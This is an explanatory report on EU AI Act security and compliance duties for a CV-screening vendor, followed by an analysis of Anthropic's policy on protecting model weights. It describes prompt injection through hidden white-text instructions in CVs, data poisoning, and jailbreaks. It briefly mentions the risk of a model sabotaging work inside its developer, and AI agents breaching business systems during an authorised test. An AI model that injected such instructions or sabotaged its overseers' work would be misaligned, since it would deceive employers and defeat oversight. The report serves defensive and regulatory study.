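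Suppose a vendor with 60 employees sells a CV-screening product to a retailer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through a similar case. The retailer installs a program that collects applications and filters out hidden text. The program sends each CV to the vendor's scoring service, which runs on another company's general-purpose language model. A recruiter then receives a ranked shortlist. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

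Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare for a human assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, though an authority can overrule them. The vendor's system does not qualify because it ranks applicants by suitability, which is profiling, and the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

### What goes into the file

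Under Article 11, the vendor must write technical documentation for reviewers before it puts the product on the market, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which mix governance and security: the system's intended purpose, design and limits, the origin of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, signed and dated test reports, the risk management process and the plan for monitoring after sale. The entry on security is only the phrase "cybersecurity measures put in place", so an engineer has to look to Article 15 for what those measures should achieve.

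The Act puts these duties on the vendor as a company and lets it decide which department does what. However, Article 17 requires a quality management system with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The table gives one sensible way to divide the duties for a vendor of this size.

| Part | Likely author | Security evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Product manager and compliance officer | Threat model, with the harm each attack could do to applicants |
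| Description and data (Article 11, Annex IV) | Engineers and data scientists | Source of the training CVs; versions of other companies' components |
| Logs (Article 12) | Engineers | The events that the product records, such as each CV the filter altered |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Designers, advised by recruiters | Tests of whether a recruiter can override a ranking or stop the product |
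| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Data scientists and security engineers | Results of attack tests, and the weaknesses still open |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Compliance officer | Procedures for approving changes |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Product manager | Customers' reports of attacks; changes in the filter's error rate |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Compliance officer and head of security | Contact list; rules for preserving evidence |

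The quality management and incident procedures are separate records from the technical documentation, but the vendor must keep all of them for ten years after the product goes on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation and meet some of the quality management rules in a simplified way.

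The handover in the first row is the most likely to go wrong. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and the vendor must judge any remaining risk acceptable. A security engineer's threat model will usually rank attacks by harm to the vendor, with theft of the model near the top. Theft of the model doesn't hurt a rejected applicant, who may however lose a job because somebody else cheated the ranking. The engineer and the compliance officer need to reorder the list together by harm to applicants, or the threat model in the file won't prioritize the risks that Article 9 covers.

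### The attacks in Article 15(5)

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Paragraph 5 lists weaknesses specific to AI and requires the vendor, "where appropriate", to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them.

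Data poisoning means tampering with training data, for example by adding 300 invented applications to the vendor's data that all show graduates of one college doing well. Model poisoning means tampering with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the vendor downloads and builds on. Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion, are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Confidentiality attacks extract information, for instance by sending the scoring service thousands of test CVs to work out whose applications it learned from. The list ends with "model flaws", which are weaknesses that an attacker could use rather than a type of attack.

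The list does not mention prompt injection, but a CV with an instruction in white text to rank the applicant first is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake, so the vendor would be unwise to rely on the omission. An insider is a harder case, because it is doubtful that an employee with permission to edit the labels, like the friend in the insurer's claims office, is an unauthorised third party. The vendor would have to address that case under the more specific wording on data poisoning and under Article 10, which covers the quality of training data.

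Article 15 requires the vendor to publish its accuracy figures in the instructions for use but sets no pass mark, and no provision limits the share of hidden instructions that may get through. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether a vendor has completed and recorded its robustness tests, so a vendor could truthfully answer yes even if its system did badly on them.

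The list also leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as someone using a stolen password to get into the server that hosts the model. According to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, attackers may also exploit the underlying computer infrastructure, and providers should take it into account as appropriate.

### Who checks the file, and against which standards

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its system meets the high-risk requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the procedure is "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. No outsider has to read the provider's technical documentation before the first sale. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks that its development and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration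 of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, must assess the system. The CV vendor can assess its own system whether or not it follows a standard.

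A provider would still gain from following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. EN 18286 supports Article 17 and leaves Article 15 to other standards, so the line "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its scope.

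The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives its public comment period as 15 May to 14 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote if the response to a draft is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. That would save months but could put known faults into the first edition. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), describes the draft as covering security specific to AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity", so the vendor will need another standard for its passwords and servers.

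These delays are the main reason the rules do not yet apply. The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission also missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, publishing a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

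Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. According to a recital in the omnibus, one lawful sale before the deadline covers later copies of the same design. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design without a conformity assessment, and has a reason to avoid improvements that would end the exemption.

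### What the buyer must do

The retailer receives the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must describe the product's purpose, accuracy, known limits and tested level of cybersecurity, but it has no general right to see the technical documentation. Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the ranking, and make sure any data it supplies suits the product's purpose. It must also monitor the product, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think the product endangers people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the national authority.

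Human resources staff will do most of this, but the IT department will probably hold the logs, and Article 26 does not require the two departments to compare what they notice.

The retailer can also become a provider by accident. In CERRE's example, its human resources department reconfigures a screening product to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification, and Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who makes such a modification. The retailer would then have to produce a file and conduct a conformity assessment for a product it didn't build.

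The original vendor must then help. The European Union specified in the omnibus that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the vendor clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one, but a vendor can hardly rule that out when it sells a CV screener that is already high-risk. Article 25 also requires the vendor and its language model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. This requirement is separate from the Act's duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

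CERRE also considers a less clear case, in which a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. The company may then have a recruitment system even though nobody bought one. CERRE finds the law uncertain here, and more so when an agent takes up such a task on its own. A governance officer will learn about this use only by asking the recruiters or getting the assistant's usage logs from whoever runs it.

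### Security patches and substantial modifications

When a security engineer finds a way to cheat the ranking, it makes sense to fix it that day. But if the fix is a "substantial modification", Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, and the Act has no general exemption for urgent patches.

Under Article 3(23), as CERRE sets it out, a change made after the product goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page has slightly broader wording, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals aren't binding, but a cautious lawyer will take this wording into account.

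Suppose applicants discover that the vendor's filter misses instructions in tiny grey type. Engineers retrain the filter on 2,000 examples, and it now catches nearly all of them. But it also damages 9 honest CVs in every 1,000, up from 2, and most of the new errors affect applicants who use accessible templates, which contain hidden labels for screen readers. The product's intended purpose is the same, but the retraining has probably affected compliance because the product is now less accurate for disabled applicants. If so, and if the vendor did not plan for such a change, the patch is a substantial modification. If the error rate had stayed at 2 in 1,000 for everyone, the vendor could have treated the retraining as maintenance. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE discusses, allows this for software updates that do not affect compliance.

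The vendor can use Annex IV to document planned changes in advance. It could state there that it will retrain the filter monthly and release a new version only if it damages no more than 3 CVs in 1,000 for any group of applicants. The Act explicitly mentions this arrangement for systems that continue to learn after sale, and the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general test should protect other planned updates too. The patch in the example would still fail because it damages 9 CVs in 1,000, but the engineers would know before release that they needed a new assessment or a better filter.

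Replacing the base model is a bigger step. The vendor might move to a newer language model because it resists hidden instructions better, or because the supplier is withdrawing the old one. Every score may shift, so the accuracy figures in the instructions, the comparisons between groups and the attack results all describe the old product. CERRE says that whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A vendor could try to anticipate it by declaring that any successor model may be used if it passes a fixed set of tests. That seems defensible for a minor update from the same supplier. It is much weaker for a new generation of model, because fixed tests cannot cover abilities or faults that nobody knew about when the vendor wrote them. Without a specific plan, the vendor should assume that the replacement is substantial.

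This takes less time than it may appear to. The vendor does its own assessment, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor, and under the general product guide it doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. In the meantime, it can switch off the scoring service, which requires no assessment, while recruiters read the CVs themselves. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action immediately when its system doesn't comply, and disabling the system is one of the permitted actions. The conflict is greater for a medical device, where a notified body may have to be involved.

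CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office, which is preparing guidelines on these rules, could consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes has together become substantial. It also sensibly recommends writing the guidelines for engineers and product teams as much as for lawyers, since an engineer will usually decide whether a patch goes to the compliance officer. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the report, so its warnings against a strict reading of "substantial" deserve some caution. This concern applies less to the proposal for periodic checks, which would add to companies' work.

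### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. It covers the vendor's product because the retailer installs a program, and it also covers the scoring service that the program needs to work. If the retailer only used a website, the product would probably fall outside this law, although other security rules might apply to the vendor. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance addresses how the law treats such services, among other questions, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

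A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the omnibus repeated it in the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find. The rule applies only as far as the vendor's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers what Article 15 requires, so the vendor would have to address data poisoning and the other attacks on AI, in addition to conventional testing of servers and passwords. The vendor would still have to show under the AI Act that the product is accurate and robust and that recruiters can oversee it. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for CV screening.

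The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act define substantial modification in almost the same way, but they cover different risks. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns security, and its recitals treat an update as routine if it reduces security risk without changing the product's purpose. The retrained filter is that kind of update, but it can still be a substantial modification under the AI Act because it disadvantages disabled applicants while keeping out cheats. A security team that checks only the Cyber Resilience Act would release it believing the update was routine.

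The Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to issue security updates separately from new functions. Separating updates would also help the vendor under the AI Act, because an urgent fix combined with a new base model has to wait for the model's assessment.

### Two sets of reporting deadlines

The vendor must report some events under each law, to different authorities and at very different speeds.

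| | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A vulnerability in the product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
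| Who receives it | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The national computer security incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| First deadline | 15 days after awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness |
| Later deadlines | None fixed; the provider may complete an initial report later | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the fuller notice of an incident |
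| In practice from | 2 December 2027 for CV screening | 11 September 2026 |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If the provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, under the omnibus it reports to the AI Office instead, with some exceptions.

Suppose the vendor learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that applicants are using tiny grey type to reach the shortlist. If it has reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It may have nothing to report under the AI Act, since cheating in a job application does not by itself breach anyone's fundamental rights. The engineers then release the retrained filter, and three weeks later the retailer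 finds that the product has been rejecting disabled applicants. That could breach equality law and so count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but because there is no attacker, there is nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The security team would handle the first report and the compliance officer the second, although the decision about the filter connects the two incidents.

A delay by the retailer can shorten the vendor's time to investigate a serious incident. The retailer, as deployer, must inform the vendor immediately, but the wording of Article 73 allows the 15-day reporting period to start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". If a recruiter takes ten days to mention the problem, the vendor may have five left to find out what happened.

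Article 73 also requires the vendor to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who experiments with the live filter to see what went wrong could destroy the evidence, so the vendor should first save a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

### The case against self-assessment

The vendor decides what its product is for, which attacks to test, how many successful attacks to tolerate, which future changes to declare in advance and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then assesses its own work and signs the result. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a vendor that defines it very broadly will rarely have to repeat it.

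Defenders of self-assessment can point out that a false declaration is risky. Authorities can demand the file and test the product, and the fine for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But for a smaller company the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a vendor with a turnover of €8 million would pay at most €240,000. More importantly, somebody has to suspect a problem first. Injuries to patients can reveal a faulty medical device, but a rejected applicant can't see how the product ranked anyone else. Enforcement also depends on national authorities, and the omnibus cites their late creation as one reason for postponing the rules.

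The better argument for self-assessment is that notified bodies are few, and if every recruitment product needed one, the retrained filter might wait months for approval while applicants kept cheating. An outside assessor would also examine one version on one date and would know the product less well than its engineers. The legislators evidently regarded self-assessment as open to review, since Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

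That reply justifies letting vendors assess their own patches. It is less convincing for the first release, when nobody is waiting for an urgent fix and the vendor has the strongest commercial reason to overlook a bad result. An independent attack test at that point would take weeks, not months, and the file would then contain at least one document written by someone who doesn't profit from the sale. The Act does not require such a test for a CV-screening product, but the retailer can require one in the contract.

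## How Anthropic's release policy deals with the theft of model weights

The CV-screening vendor pays for access to a language model that another company trained. Theft of the model's weights is a serious danger for that company, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In September 2023, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, adopted a policy that made its release decisions depend on how well it could prevent such a theft. The policy is voluntary and separate from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, partly because the security it expected future models to need looked too hard for one company to achieve alone.

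### The original rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, defined certain dangerous abilities in advance as capability thresholds. If a model crossed one, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place to release the model, or even to keep the weights on its own servers.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

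The safeguards came in sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each set had a deployment standard, against misuse of the model by customers and staff, and a security standard, against theft and tampering. ASL-2 was the baseline, with security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required strong protection against most attempts to steal the weights. The weapons threshold triggered both ASL-3 standards. The researcher threshold triggered only the security standard and required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined but expected its security standard to protect against theft by states.

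The weapons threshold needs both standards because a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens is no use against someone who has stolen the model. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

Anthropic carried out a full capability assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard if its improvement matched what four times as much training computation would bring, or if developers had spent six months finding better ways to adapt and prompt it. Staff mapped how attackers might use the model and tested whether it had the skills those attackers would need. They tested versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training, and estimated how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

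Under the original rule, Anthropic had to act as if a model had crossed the weapons threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. For example, the rule would apply to a model that answered 80% of test questions about handling viruses correctly if nobody knew whether its answers would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

Staff put their findings in a Capability Report. If the model needed ASL-3 protections, they also wrote a Safeguards Report, which argued that these were in place. For security, this required a threat model, access controls, monitoring, checks on suppliers and software, plans for audits, and enough security staff, which Anthropic estimated at 5–10% of its employees.

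The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on both reports. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, but they didn't need the consent of either.

The Safeguards Report is a handover from security to governance, and the decision that follows is both a lifecycle approval and a risk acceptance. A chief executive who has read it can't later claim not to have known the state of the defences. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and has to judge whether the defences are good enough to start selling the model. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that both reports existed without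 considering whether they were right.

If the safeguards weren't ready, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If those were also inadequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable as the original until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

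### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out a need for them, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company ruled out a need for ASL-4, and it kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

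The original rule worked as intended here, and early preparation helped. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have the stronger protections whether or not the tests required them. ASL-3 eventually involved more than 100 new security controls. If the engineers had started only when the test results arrived, the company would have had to choose between a long delay and a lenient interpretation of the results.

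The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes a second, and nearly 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

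Another control requires an employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's authorisation. The permission expires after a limited period. Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on staff computers and requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code.

At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security and related areas, just inside the range the company had set. Anthropic also cited its ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates and its SOC 2 report. It also commissions outside specialists to simulate attacks, and these tests are better evidence of how well it can prevent theft. The company acknowledged that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them.

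### Which thieves the standard covers

The ASL-3 security standard does not cover every possible thief. The table shows where version 2.2 draws the line.

| Attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Private groups | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
| States | Broad campaigns that use known techniques | Operations aimed specifically at Anthropic |
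| Employees | Those with no access to systems that process the weights | Those who have access or can request it, and those working for a state |

Anthropic excluded the best-resourced attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. A state with a weapons programme, for instance, already employs people who know more than Opus 4. But a state could also sell or publish the weights, and then people without any expertise would have them.

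The line for employees was new in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls this version a minor revision. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

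Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threshold concerns a danger that arises when many people can use an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's protections, than through theft. It also thinks employees add little to the risk, because few of them could steal the weights. The danger at the researcher threshold is mainly that a model sabotages work inside the company, which it could do without anyone stealing the weights.

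Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but it can patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, whereas an employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model permanently. Two-party control restrains the excluded employees, so in practice Anthropic does defend against them, but under version 2.2 it no longer had to show that the defence was good enough.

There is no evidence that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, and it published the change. But anyone told on 22 May that ASL-3 was in place would have had to read a footnote to learn what that meant. A company can meet its own security standard by strengthening its defences or by narrowing the standard. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes, so the board has to understand security well enough to recognise when a change like this matters.

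### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include ASL-3. The stronger security that it used to associate with ASL-4 is now a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic describes using a scale from RAND, a US research institute.

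A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals looking for an easy opportunity, and Level 3 organised cybercriminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and Level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 is probably closest to Level 3, but it doesn't cover the insiders most likely to succeed.

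Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares version 3.4 with version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals and other non-state groups | ASL-3 required once a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Theft by states | ASL-4 security expected at higher thresholds | Security roughly at RAND Level 4, as a recommendation to the industry |
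| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion of weights or a pause in training | No general duty to pause; delays promised in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Published evidence | Summaries of the Capability and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a safety roadmap |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus the board and the trust if competitors' risks are a major part of the case |

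Anthropic still promises to delay only what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. In version 3.1, the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it didn't commit to doing so.

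A Risk Report covers more than the old reports did. It describes possible threats, test results and current protections, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Staff must disclose where the company departed from the protections it described last time. If Anthropic proceeds despite high industry-wide risk, largely because competitors' models would pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2 they were only informed, so for this kind of decision Anthropic has strengthened its governance while promising less security.

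The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. One goal was to start research projects on unconventional ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026, Anthropic had started the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The projects may eventually produce protection against states, but under the new policy Anthropic can release a model before they do.

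Outsiders may also see more than before. Under version 3.4, an independent reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions were justified. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, so one of them might read the security chapter without seeing the test results. Since version 3.2, the trust has approved the choice of reviewers and been able to request reviews that the policy does not require.

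Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but version 3.4 only requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. The company explains that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with all cleared staff. Restricting access is sensible because every extra reader might leak the details of a defence, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice a mistake in the assessment.

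### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

One argument for the rewrite is that strict security requirements can discourage a company from admitting that its model is dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's justifications. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

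Suppose protecting the weights against states would cost $1 billion and take two years, and a new model does well on most of the relevant tests but badly on a few. If the two executives decide that the model has crossed the threshold, they commit the company to spending the money and going two years without its best product. Formally, the doubt should count against release, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt there is, and the same executives could ask for another round of tests or give more weight to the few the model failed.

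This argument is about requirements that a company can't easily afford. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections before it had proof that they were necessary, which seems to count against the argument, but the company also found that it could implement them at a reasonable cost.

In a more recent example, Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold. The company added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold. The incentive explains these events poorly. Declaring the threshold crossed would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the model's risks, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6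 anyway. The incentive argument is therefore mostly a prediction about thresholds that no model had yet reached.

Even if the prediction is right, a company could respond in more than one way. It could let the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold be made by people who wouldn't bear the burden of declaring it, for instance the trust. Anthropic instead chose to reduce that burden, which makes it easier to be honest but also removes a reason to build the defences. Anthropic itself credits the old rule with pushing it to develop the ASL-3 safeguards.

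### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's objections

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. One is that thresholds turned out to be much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Uncertain results make it harder to persuade other companies or governments to act.

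Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubts that one company can meet the highest security requirements alone, citing RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but Anthropic now recommends roughly Level 4 security to the industry, and RAND's remark doesn't show that Level 4 is out of reach.

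The policy responds to a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused to improve its security while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic thinks it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but object to parts of the solution.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. People notice when a company stops selling its best product, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. They also think the company could have promised more on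 its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the new policy. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the footnote about competitors had always made the promise conditional. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow.

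That preference is reasonable, but it makes independent checking more important, and Williams and Freund consider such checking the weak part of the new policy. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances. Self-reporting is a particular problem for security. Customers can try to jailbreak a released model and publish the result, but outsiders need Anthropic's permission to legitimately test how fast data could leave the servers that hold the weights. Whatever its competitors did, Anthropic could have promised to let an independent team attempt a theft before each major release and to publish whether it succeeded.

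### Other developers and the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards, including security controls, before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

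Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit about security. Its 2025 versions match each dangerous capability to a recommended RAND security level, with Level 2 for help with weapons of mass destruction and up to Level 4 for automating AI research. The company also says that whether it adopts these measures may depend on whether other developers do the same.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against attack. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then put suitable measures in place. It must describe those measures in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. If somebody steals the weights, the company must report the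 theft within five days of learning of it.

The Code does not set a RAND level, so a signatory has considerable freedom in choosing its security goal. But the Code includes insiders among the threats without making the distinction that Anthropic made in May 2025. A signatory that excluded every employee with access to the weights from those threats would have difficulty explaining how it was protecting against insiders at all.

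### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security company got into Anthropic's computers without coming near the model weights. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company, Cathedral, a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was testing Anthropic's defences under a programme that lets outsiders look for and report weaknesses. Its AI agents found ways into sales, human resources and IT systems through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the data the agents reached included salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

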